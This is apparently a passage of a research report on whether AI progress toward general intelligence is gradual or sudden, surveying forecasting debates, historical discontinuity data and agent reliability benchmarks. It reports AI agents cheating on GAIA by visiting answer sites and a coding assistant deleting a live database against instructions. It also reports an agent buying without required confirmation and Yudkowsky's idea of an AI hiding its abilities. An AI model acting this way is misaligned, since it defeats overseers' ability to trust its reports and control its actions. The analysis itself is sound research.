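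There were also intermediate steps between apes and modern humans. *Homo erectus* probably had language but not mathematics, and it spread across most of the Old World. But these steps may have passed quickly. Alexander compares the seven million years since the split from chimpanzees with the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. He calls the comparison forced, and it is, because nothing links the pace of evolution to the pace of AI progress. Still, it shows that intermediate steps need not leave people much time to react.

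Christiano's reply greatly weakens the chimpanzee argument, and Alexander came to think the example deserves little weight. But the reply gives reason to expect gradual progress only in abilities that developers are working to improve. If they measure and reward success on short, well-defined tasks, for example, they could neglect the ability to learn on the job, much as evolution wasn't selecting apes for their ability to develop technology. An easy change that supplied the missing ability might then have a sudden effect.

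### Smooth on which measure?

Yudkowsky's other answer is that progress can be smooth in hindsight, on a well-chosen measure, and still surprise people on everything they care about. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though researchers can measure it only vaguely. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal about a better test score, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Later, someone finds the right measure and shows that progress was a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

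Yudkowsky also denies that a system with most of the ideas will have most of the impact. He points out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of the same ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. Another of his examples is the Wright brothers, who built the first airplane that flew at all rather than enlarging an earlier machine that flew badly.

He has two further reasons to think economic output would give little warning. Regulation can keep useful AI off the market, so self-driving cars might work for years before they add much to growth. A dangerous AI might hide its abilities until it is strong enough to act. In either case, output would stay near its old trend while AI's abilities rose steadily.

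Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree about every point on a curve and still disagree about whether it was gradual. With enough freedom to choose the measure afterwards, someone can make almost any history look smooth, so a claim of continuity can be tested only if its defender names the measure in advance. Christiano named world output. Yudkowsky's objections are good reasons to doubt that output tracks ability closely, but they also make his own view harder to test, because it would then be consistent even with an economy that showed no unusual growth.

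### Hanson on many small parts

Christiano's argument could be right even if intelligence has a simple core, as long as people find weak versions of it first. The economist Robin Hanson, who defended gradual progress ten years earlier, doubted that any single insight could make so much difference. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this in 2008.

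Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that works in private on a set of tools that help improve one another, until it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962, Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968, his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Yet these inventions did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

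Hanson doubted that Engelbart had missed some key insight. He thought that even a trip forward in time to see modern software would not have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. If general intelligence is similar, it consists of many parts and much accumulated know-how, and no small team can leap far ahead by discovering one principle. Hanson thought that tools often improve one another in bursts, but that at most three bursts in history had been large and lasting enough to change the world economy's growth rate substantially.

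He did not claim that every technology works this way. He called a design "lumpy" when its quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones, and he expected competitors' results to differ more when designs are lumpy. Yudkowsky accepted this but focused mostly on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A better mouse did little to make Engelbart a better inventor, but greater intelligence might directly make an AI better at designing its successor.

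Language models give each side some support. Their knowledge comes from an enormous body of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content. But they learned it through one general training procedure, and nobody had to build a separate part for chemistry or law. This is lumpier than Hanson's picture suggests. He also expected the first human-level AI to be an uploaded human brain, but machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading technology. So the know-how needed for AI may be vast, as Hanson thought, but not slow to collect.

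### How often past technologies jumped

Both sides also argue from precedent. Yudkowsky cites Bitcoin, nuclear bombs and AlphaGo, and Christiano cites computers, ships and chess programs. Since either side can pick examples that suit it, a systematic count is more informative. AI Impacts attempted one in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it expanded until 2020.

AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine now reaches 800, the record has risen 200 units in five years. That would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the machine is 95 years early. AI Impacts called a jump moderate if it came 10 to 100 years early and large if it came at least 100 years early. It also called a jump "robust" if it clearly broke with the earlier trend and was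 not just a product of patchy data.

They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one large jump. Many of these jumps were not robust. Only ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust, and 12 of the 38 trends contained such a jump. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events:

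- an Egyptian pyramid, the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, counted separately
- the first nonstop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor that worked at an unusually high temperature

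Nuclear weapons made the largest clear break from an earlier trend. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives relative to the same weight of TNT rose from about 0.5 to 2. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500, equivalent to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

Some of the jumps came from smooth progress. Early airplanes gained speed and range year by year, but they could not compete for the transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When two pilots did so in 1919, their plane averaged about four times the speed of the fastest ocean liner, so years of steady improvement appeared in the record as a single jump. Grace thinks an observer could have predicted the similar jump from missiles, because a missile has to travel at thousands of miles per hour to cross an ocean. A jump in ability is therefore weak evidence of a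 jump in how the technology works.

The result also depends on how one extends the old trend. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if one assumes that ship sizes grow linearly or exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and extending that curve instead shrinks the lead to 11 or 13 years.

### What the record can show about AI

The study found that a typical trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, or about 1% per decade. Anyone who expects such a jump on a particular measure of AI therefore needs evidence specific to AI. The figure is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. Still, jumps accounted for about 14% of the progress in the average trend, and Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought.

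Some evidence also supports Christiano's view that jumps are rarer where people are pushing hardest. The researchers separated features of products, such as a ship's size, from other measures, such as how well a treatment works. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. People seldom build ships only to make them large, so a determined builder can suddenly outdo everyone. Grace still listed the effect of effort as an open question.

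Only two of the trends came from AI. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at once. Image recognition made no such jump either when AlexNet, an influential neural network, won a major contest in 2012, although the earlier trend covered only two years. Two cases are limited evidence about AI, and neither involves a system with much generality.

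Measuring jumps in years also makes them harder to find in a fast-moving field. If a score doubles every year, a system that multiplies it by ten in one step is only about 3.3 years early, so AI Impacts would not count it even as a moderate jump, though users might still find the change dramatic. AI Impacts also sets aside measures that start at zero, because the first step on them is infinitely fast progress. The first telephone, for example, raises the number of telephones from none to one. AI Impacts argues that an important invention should also produce a jump on some older, broader measure, such as the ability to make a profit. But on the view of Ruthenis or Deutsch, general intelligence does go from absent to present, and it might have little effect on profits at first.

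The choice of measure can also hide a jump. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar when nuclear weapons arrived. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected to using cost to make the bomb look ordinary, arguing that the bomb mattered because physics allowed an explosive about a million times more energy-dense than any chemical one. Both measures are legitimate, but cost helps explain how quickly a technology spreads through an economy, while energy density helps show whether something has become possible for the first time.

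### Ngo's scale of time-limited experts

If generality comes by degrees, forecasters need a way to measure it. Ngo proposes one in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. He calls a system a *t*-AGI if it can outperform most human experts at most kinds of intellectual work when each expert gets only time *t* per task. The AI has no time limit.

A one-second AGI can recognize objects and answer trivia questions. A one-minute AGI can answer questions about a short passage, and a one-hour AGI can sit an exam or diagnose a patient. A one-day AGI can develop a new app or negotiate a business deal, and a one-month AGI can found a startup or make scientific discoveries. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI would beat humans at basically everything, because people can nearly always split longer projects into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. For superintelligence, he also specifies a number of people,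 and has in mind a system that would outperform all eight billion humans working together for a year.

Ngo chose time because he thinks staying coherent over a long task is very difficult, even for humans. He gives two main reasons this is difficult for AI. As a task goes on, a language model gets further from the situations in its training data. Practice on long tasks also takes more computing power and real time, so developers can collect fewer examples. In 2023 he used the scale to make predictions for specific dates. The research group METR later measured time horizons, which rest on a similar idea but usually cover a narrower range of work.

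One commenter objected that the length of a task matters less than what a person does during it. The commenter had once spent a month or two designing a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with light. Nothing like it existed on the internet, so the work required a whole set of new concepts. Afterwards, the commenter could answer unfamiliar questions about it almost immediately. Summarizing a 10,000-page book might also take a person a month, but much of that work is reading, which AI can do quickly. The commenter expected that language models would soon manage the summary but would never manage the lidar research.

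Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once. He predicted only that it would master them closer together in time than someone without his scale would expect. He also thought the book was harder than it looked, because an expert given a month would explore the connections among its ideas, and AI would take longer to match that quality. The objection is close to Byrnes's view that language models lack a way to learn truly unfamiliar things. If he is right, *t* could keep rising on familiar work while AI remained unable to do some tasks of the same length.

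### DeepMind's levels, and one system on both scales

Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade systems by how well they perform instead of how long they can work. This is the "Levels of AGI" framework, whose performance scale runs from Level 0, no AI, to Level 5:

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
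| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Each level can apply to a narrow system or a general one. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* classes AlphaGo as a "Virtuoso Narrow AI" and the chatbots of 2024 as only "Emerging AGI". The chatbots were much broader than AlphaGo but much less skilled relative to human experts. The framework grades autonomy separately, because people may not let even a very capable system act alone.

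Suppose testers compare an imaginary AI system with professionals in five fields, on tasks that take the professionals an hour, a day or a month. The table gives the percentage of professionals the system beats.

| Field | One-hour tasks | One-day tasks | One-month tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 96 | 88 | 45 |
| Law | 93 | 70 | 30 |
| Scientific research | 91 | 62 | 25 |
| Accounting | 80 | 55 | 20 |
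| Event planning | 60 | 40 | 10 |

If these five fields represent all cognitive work, the system is a one-day AGI, because it beats most professionals on one-day tasks in four of the five. It does not beat most professionals on one-month tasks in any field.

The system's DeepMind level depends on which column the testers use. On one-hour tasks it reaches the 90th percentile in three fields out of five, so it is an Expert AGI if three out of five counts as "most tasks". On one-day tasks it is only Competent, and on one-month tasks it is at best Emerging. Ngo's scale doesn't measure the margin of victory, so beating 55% of accountants counts for as much as beating 88% of programmers. A forecaster who wants to know how good a system is and how long a task it can handle needs the whole table.

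The ratings also hide some progress. An update that raised every one-day and one-month score by five points would change neither the system's *t* nor its level on one-day tasks, though its users would probably notice. Another equally small gain might then move it up a level. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the DeepMind framework does not fully specify how to turn percentiles into levels and has no fixed procedure for revising its levels or choosing its tests. If a company announces that its model has reached a new level, the model may have improved only slightly, or the tests may have changed.

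### Can a smooth scale hide a jump?

The main objection to using these scales as evidence for the gradual view is that they describe progress without explaining it. One principle of the original framework, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is to focus on capabilities rather than processes. DeepMind's later framework does the same. Burnell and colleagues describe intelligence in the original levels as continuous and multidimensional, but their tests measure what a system can accomplish, not how. Neither framework could directly detect a threshold in how systems work.

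An average can also rise smoothly even when its components change abruptly. Suppose a test covers 100 skills, each of which a model either lacks completely or has completely. If the model gains four skills a month, its score climbs steadily from 0% to 100% in 25 months. A believer in thresholds could say that the crucial component of general intelligence might likewise appear suddenly without causing a jump in the average.

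A defender of the gradual view can accept the many small jumps, because Christiano's claim is about how useful systems are and does not require every part of them to improve smoothly. The threshold view requires a jump in which one new component improves many unrelated abilities. In the imaginary test, the model might gain 60 skills in a month instead of four. Testers would have a good chance of seeing this if they scored abilities separately, as Burnell and colleagues propose to do for ten faculties, including learning, memory and reasoning. If the scores rose at different times and for different reasons, a single component would be a poor explanation.

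The component might still have little influence when it first appears, as Ruthenis suggests. Its effects would then appear gradually in the scores, and the two views would predict similar scores until the component became dominant.

Smooth progress so far also cannot rule out a future jump. Fermi's nuclear pile showed some warning signs before it crossed its threshold, but nobody yet knows which AI score, if any, would show them before a jump in generality.

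## The case that dependability is what remains

Some people think AI is already general and that the remaining task is to make it dependable. If they are right, it is a mistake to wait for a future jump in generality.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who dates AGI to the first large language models, made this case in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig, a co-author of a standard AI textbook. They granted that the models had many flaws but expected people to look back on them as the first true examples of AGI, much as people now regard ENIAC, from 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC's vacuum tubes often burned out, so a machine can be general long before it is dependable.

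Toner makes a weaker claim. She thinks the original ChatGPT, from November 2022, was below human level in most ways but "general" in a sense that no AI had been before large language models. She concludes only that the term "AGI" had stopped being useful, not that AGI had arrived.

*AGI is Here*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, goes further. Its author, a programmer, lists four things that he would have expected of AGI in 2018:

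- It can think, and reason about new problems.
- It can plan, including actions that nobody has envisioned before.
- It can achieve goals, including intermediate goals that it sets itself.
- It is flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can".

He thinks that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, which both came out that month, clearly meet the first three. The fourth is more debatable, since neither model can make a peanut butter sandwich. He attributes this more to the harness than to the model, and expects that with some advances in robotics these models could make one, perhaps at great expense. He calls the result "minimum viable AGI", and admits that it lacks continual learning, full perception and a body.

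The fourth criterion requires only an attempt. An agent that tries every kind of office task and fails at a third of them could pass, so someone can believe both that AGI is here and that it shouldn't handle accounts unsupervised. One commenter rejected this standard as too lenient, arguing that people coined "AGI" to contrast with AI that does some things as well as a human but not others, so a system with exceptions is still narrow. Another pointed out that the author mostly used the models for coding, their strongest area, and that they were much less competent elsewhere. The author replied to his critics that he had not meant to give a rigorous argument.

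A more serious objection is that dependability may not be the only thing missing. One commenter named two large gaps. Agents in early 2026 could handle only tasks of about 12 hours of human work before they needed help, and that length shrinks if the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%. They also lacked continual learning, which the commenter thought would take a new design and not just larger models, so a solution might be six months or six years away. Another commenter suspected that agents that update their own notes and work in groups already have a weak form of continual learning. The dependability view holds only if something like this is true. If continual learning takes a new mechanism, better reliability alone will not produce a system that can learn a job over time.

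### Each nine costs as much as the last

Even if reliability is all that remains, achieving it could take a long time. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy described progress as a "march of nines", in which each additional nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and reaching 99% and then 99.9% adds the second and third. Karpathy based this rule on his five years at Tesla, where his self-driving team got through two or three nines.

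If each nine takes the same amount of work *W*, the failure rate after total work *w* is 10^(−*w*/*W*). The first unit of work raises the success rate by 90 percentage points, the second by 9 and the third by 0.9. Progress therefore seems almost to stop when measured by the success rate, even though each unit of work cuts the failure rate tenfold. The curve has no threshold in ability. But an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and needs to succeed 99.999% of the time still has four nines to go, which would take four times the work it took to reach 90%.

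Karpathy's rule relates reliability to work, not time, so it can't be used to predict a date. If each nine takes one unit of work, and developers do one unit this year, two the next and four the year after, they add one nine in the first year and four in the third.

He offered the rule as a lesson from experience and did not derive it. Later nines may take more work, because failures become harder to find. At 99% success, developers see about ten failures in 1,000 runs, but at 99.99% they need about 100,000 runs to see as many. But a better underlying model can remove many kinds of failure at once, which would add several nines with little extra work.

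Patel raised a version of this second point. He argued that much of the work on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now supply from the start. Putting an AI to work in a new profession might therefore be more like taking a working driverless car to a new city than inventing one. Karpathy accepted that language models have more general intelligence and that software is far easier to change than anything physical, but he thought the models still made too many mistakes and had too many gaps to generalize so easily.

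How many nines of reliability a job needs depends on how serious a failure would be. Karpathy distinguished casual programming, where bugs do little harm, from software that holds people's personal data, where one mistake could leak millions of Social Security numbers. Patel added that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years. A coding agent with a similar error rate per unit of work would make a mistake much sooner, because it works much faster.

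In the same 2025 interview, Karpathy said that agents needed more intelligence, continual learning and better use of computers as well as dependability, and he guessed that this would take about a decade. He later reported a sudden change in how he worked with coding agents. His argument about nines is therefore best read as an account of how long the last stage lasts, not as evidence that AI has reached it.

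### Why no level of ability would be a turning point

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion from economics. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that no level of capability will bring sudden effects. They contrast AGI with the Manhattan Project, whose success was obvious and immediately changed the world, and expect neither to be true of AGI.

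Their main example is an imaginary successor to o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that could search the web and use other tools as it reasoned. The successor would always find the right web page and could download and run any program it needed. It would be superhuman at chess, because it could download a chess engine. It would satisfy some definitions of AGI, yet Narayanan and Kapoor think it would probably fail badly at many real tasks, and it could not learn new skills from experience without further training. When they wrote, no company had released a useful agent for booking travel, although people find this easy. They thought that agents like o3 did well only where mistakes had minor consequences.

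Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people also need time to put a technology to use. Companies have to build products and retrain workers, and governments have to write laws. With electricity, computers and the internet, this took decades. They think most of the work of making AI useful is specific to each field, so AI may become good enough to automate most tasks in one job years before it does so in another. In this report's terms, they expect many separate thresholds in the use of AI, spread out enough over time that the whole economy changes gradually.

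They apply similar reasoning to the danger of losing control of AI. They define capability as the capacity to solve a given task and power as the ability to change the world. An AI system gets power from people, who decide what it can access and whether anyone checks its work. They argue that no level of capability makes AI uncontrollable by itself, and that companies have strong business reasons not to deploy it without enough oversight.

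A later study by Rabanser and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, provides some evidence for and against these claims. It describes several companies and public bodies that gave AI systems power before they were dependable. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's required confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Organizations do not always oversee AI well, even when they have good business reasons to. Coding assistants also became popular quickly despite their mistakes, because programmers could review the output. So AI may spread slowly where mistakes do serious harm and very quickly where people can easily check its work.

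Narayanan and Kapoor leave open whether there is a threshold in how AI works inside, because they care about its effects and set aside definitions based on its inner workings. Ruthenis could accept most of what they say about electricity and still expect a new kind of reasoning to appear. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that self-improving AI might have some sudden effects, and they want early warning systems for it, but they don't think any definition of AGI captures this danger.

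### How the Princeton researchers measured reliability

Karpathy's rule describes how hard it is to improve reliability, but not how quickly it is improving, which Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure. They note that engineers usually define reliability as the chance that a system will work without failure for a given time under given conditions. This definition is difficult to apply to agents, which may encounter almost any web page, tool or request. Instead, they borrowed four concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, and devised twelve metrics for them.

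| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail; whether they use the same mix of actions; whether they use the same order; whether they cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail; when data formats change; when a user words the request differently |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate; whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures; a score that combines the two |
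| Safety | How often the agent stays within its rules; how harmful its violations are |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. They describe this span as 24 months of development.

Rabanser and colleagues tested the models on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, with 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. People typically answer more than 90% of such questions correctly. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. A run succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as it should. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so the team used the other 26.

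Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words, so the remaining differences came from sources such as rounding in the hardware. They also tried five rewordings of each task, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, each use of a tool had a 20% chance of hitting a fault, or the data arrived in a different format, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00". After finishing, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then checked the records for broken rules and other errors.

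Outcome consistency is scored as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of an agent's runs at a task that succeed. Over five runs, three successes score 0.04, four score 0.36, and five successes or five failures score 1. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website that publishes the results, an early version of the formula mistakenly gave 0 to any task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded three times. Four readers spotted the mistake, and the final paper corrects it.

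Five runs is still a small sample, so the metric makes erratic agents look somewhat steadier than they are. An agent whose success depended on a fair coin should score 0, but it would occasionally succeed or fail five times in a row by luck, and its average score over many tasks would be 0.2.

The difference between occasional and consistent success can be very large. An agent with a 60% chance of success on each independent run will succeed at least once in five runs 99% of the time, but in all five only 8% of the time. A mathematician whose computer can check proofs needs only one success and can discard the failures, whereas an airline needs a success for every customer. This may partly explain why a system can prove new theorems and still mishandle routine paperwork, even if it isn't missing any faculty.

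### What improved and what barely did

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration and rule-following improved noticeably, but consistency and the ability to tell successes from failures improved little.

The scores of individual models are more mixed. The table compares two generations of models from Google and OpenAI. The Google scores come from Princeton's *Provider* page, and the OpenAI scores come from Princeton's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. All scores except accuracy run from 0 to 1.

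| Model | Test | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Telling successes from failures | Rule-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | GAIA | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
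| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Calibration improved in all three comparisons, but the score can rise without the agent getting better at judging when it is right. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a calibration score equal to its accuracy. On τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 59.0% of the time and scored 0.60 for calibration, while Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 80.8% of the time and scored 0.81. Both scores are almost exactly what an always-confident agent would get, so the newer model was apparently just as confident as the old one and more often right. Rabanser and colleagues describe every agent as severely overconfident on τ-bench, with modest improvement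 only in newer Claude models.

Other models did better. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model was right 62.8% of the time on GAIA and scored 0.88 for calibration. It would have scored much lower on calibration if it had always expressed complete certainty.

To measure whether an agent can tell its successes from its failures, the researchers compared its confidence in each success with its confidence in each failure. A score of 1 means the agent was always more confident in the success, and 0.5 is no better than chance. GPT-5.5 improved on τ-bench, but Gemini 3.5 Flash was close to chance on both τ-bench and GAIA, and did much worse than its predecessor on GAIA.

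This ability determines how much human checking an agent needs. Suppose an agent fails on 20 tasks out of 100, and its manager has time to check 20. If the agent is least confident on the tasks it fails, the manager can check those 20 and catch every mistake. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it fails, the manager will catch only about four. A company could immediately hand over most of a job to an agent of the first kind, although both kinds have the same success rate.

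Rule-following was already high on GAIA. On τ-bench, Gemini Flash broke a rule in 3% of tasks, down from 14%, while GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-5.2. The most common violation across all models was getting an amount of money wrong, such as refunding too much.

Consistency is harder to summarize. Gemini Flash's gains of 0.11 and 0.13 are substantial and don't fit well with a general claim that consistency has hardly moved. But GPT-5.5 gained only 0.03 on τ-bench, and it scored 0.60 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that test. With five runs, every task scores 0.04, 0.36 or 1, so an average of 0.60 means GPT-5.5 had mixed results on 42% to 63% of the questions. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the same calculation gives 17% to 25%. A high score can also come from consistent failure. The least accurate agent on GAIA got only 12.9% of the questions right but scored 0.84 for consistency,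 the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a problem in more ways. Agents usually chose the same kinds of action each time but took them in different orders. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82 for using the same mix of actions and 0.61 for using them in the same order.

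Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, and many had perfect or nearly perfect scores. They had more trouble when the request was worded differently. On GAIA, a rewording can lead an agent to run a different web search, and the misunderstanding then affects every later step. An airline's booking system allows fewer actions, so an agent has fewer ways to go wrong.

Someone who believes in a threshold could see these results as signs of a missing faculty. One commenter on *AGI is Here* thought that models could monitor their own thinking in coding but got confused outside it. Models' poor self-knowledge on GAIA's open-ended questions fits this suggestion, but it also fits the simpler explanation that developers have not yet trained models to recognize when they are likely to fail on such questions. The study measures behavior, so its results can't show which explanation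 is right.

### How far does reliability lag behind?

The overall reliability score is a plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Averaged over both tests, the least accurate agent on Princeton's tracker was right 16.7% of the time and scored 0.69 for reliability. The most accurate was right 80.0% of the time and scored 0.85. Accuracy differed by 63 percentage points but reliability by only 0.16, which looks like a large disparity.

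Much of reliability's lag behind accuracy comes from the scales. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability average, and the least accurate agent already scored 0.92 on it, which left almost no room for improvement. A fairer comparison uses the gap between the least accurate agent's score and a perfect score. The most accurate agent's scores were higher by about 76% of that gap in accuracy and about 52% in reliability. Reliability still lags, but less than it appears to from the raw scores.

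The parts of the average also depend partly on accuracy. The predictability score is based on the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so for an agent that is always fully confident, it equals accuracy. The researchers wanted metrics that were independent of accuracy, but they acknowledge that their way of separating the two is only one of several. Different weights could also change the ranking of agents. They recommend that a company use the metrics that matter for its own purposes instead of relying on the average.

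The evidence is narrow in other ways. Two tests can't represent all the work people might give an agent, and 26 airline tasks are very few. Each test used a single harness, and a different one might change the results considerably, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The researchers also warn that developers may need more randomness to get a model's best accuracy, which would make agents less reliable in practice than in these tests. The newest model in the study came out several months before GPT-6 Astra, so the results don't show how reliable the strongest agents of December 2026 are.

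The researchers deliberately leave safety out of the average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have a good average. They report safety separately, as one minus the chance of a violation times its average severity. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks with an average severity of 0.6, which gives a safety score of 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96. But this score is also an average, so an agent that caused the worst possible harm in 1% of tasks and none in the rest would score 0.99, higher than GPT-5.5. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by separately limiting the worst failures to about one catastrophe per billion flight hours.

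### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully report full confidence every time. Someone could therefore argue that developers should keep raising capability and let reliability follow. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept that this is true of a perfect agent, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tests and that researchers keep making harder tests as models improve. Until accuracy is perfect, two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways.

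The objection is stronger for consistency than this reply suggests. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its outcome consistency is at least (2*a* − 1)². This minimum is 0.36 at 80% success, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%, so a highly accurate agent must also be highly consistent, even if it isn't perfect. On this dimension, Karpathy's march of nines would eventually deliver reliability by itself.

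High accuracy does not guarantee that an agent's rare failures will do little harm or that the agent can recognize them, and people are more likely to miss these failures once they have stopped checking. The objection also assumes that the test covers the conditions of real use. An agent may do very well on one wording of its tasks and much worse on another, and an accuracy score based on the first wording would not show the difference.

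Consistency can also be a drawback. An agent that produces the same ideas every time is little help for brainstorming, and one that tries different approaches may solve a problem that a more predictable agent never would. Training agents to behave the same way every time could make them less inventive, so the most reliable agent for handling refunds may not be the best one for research.

### Cheating

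An agent can also complete a task in a way its user would never have accepted. During the Princeton team's study, some agents taking GAIA went straight to websites that hosted the answers, and the team had to block these sites and close two other leaks. A success rate that includes such runs overstates what an agent can do and hides the cheating.

Honesty of this kind could vary separately from capability. Two agents could each get an accuracy score of 90 out of 100, even if one worked honestly throughout and the other took a forbidden shortcut on 30 of the 90 tasks it was credited with. The second agent would really have done only 60 of the tasks, and its manager could not tell which ones without checking.

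If two companies' agents differed in this way, the cause could be training, since developers can reward honest work to different degrees, or ability, since an agent that can do a task easily gains less by cheating on it.

Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing agents that solve the same tasks equally often when cheating is impossible, then giving them the opportunity to cheat. They could also train two copies of one model differently and check whether cheating falls in one while its success rate stays the same. If it did, developers could improve this part of dependability without waiting for more capable models. If cheating fell only when models became better at the tasks, that would strengthen the case that reliability will follow from capability.

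## Truthfulness, memory and planning as separate problems or one

AI models state falsehoods, forget what they learned in earlier sessions and lose track of their plans in long projects. If each weakness has its own cause, developers can fix them one at a time, and progress toward general AI should look gradual. If they all come from one missing ability, adding it could fix them together, and progress might look like crossing a threshold.

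### The ten-ability score

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests vary together. The table gives each ability's score out of ten.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
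| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information, such as a correction that a user made last week. Their retrieval points came entirely from producing ideas and words fluently, for which both earned four of six points. Neither earned any of the four points for avoiding false statements.

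Planning looks much better, since GPT-5 got full marks. But planning is worth only one point, and the sample question is to plan a 14-day trip to three cities around the available flights and a meeting with a friend. All the facts are in the question, so a good answer is weak evidence that a model could run a project for months.

In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the official totals do not cover 2026 models. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the score measures how many areas a system covers and does not require it to transfer its skills to new conditions. A model could therefore score well because its training was very broad.

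### What a total can hide

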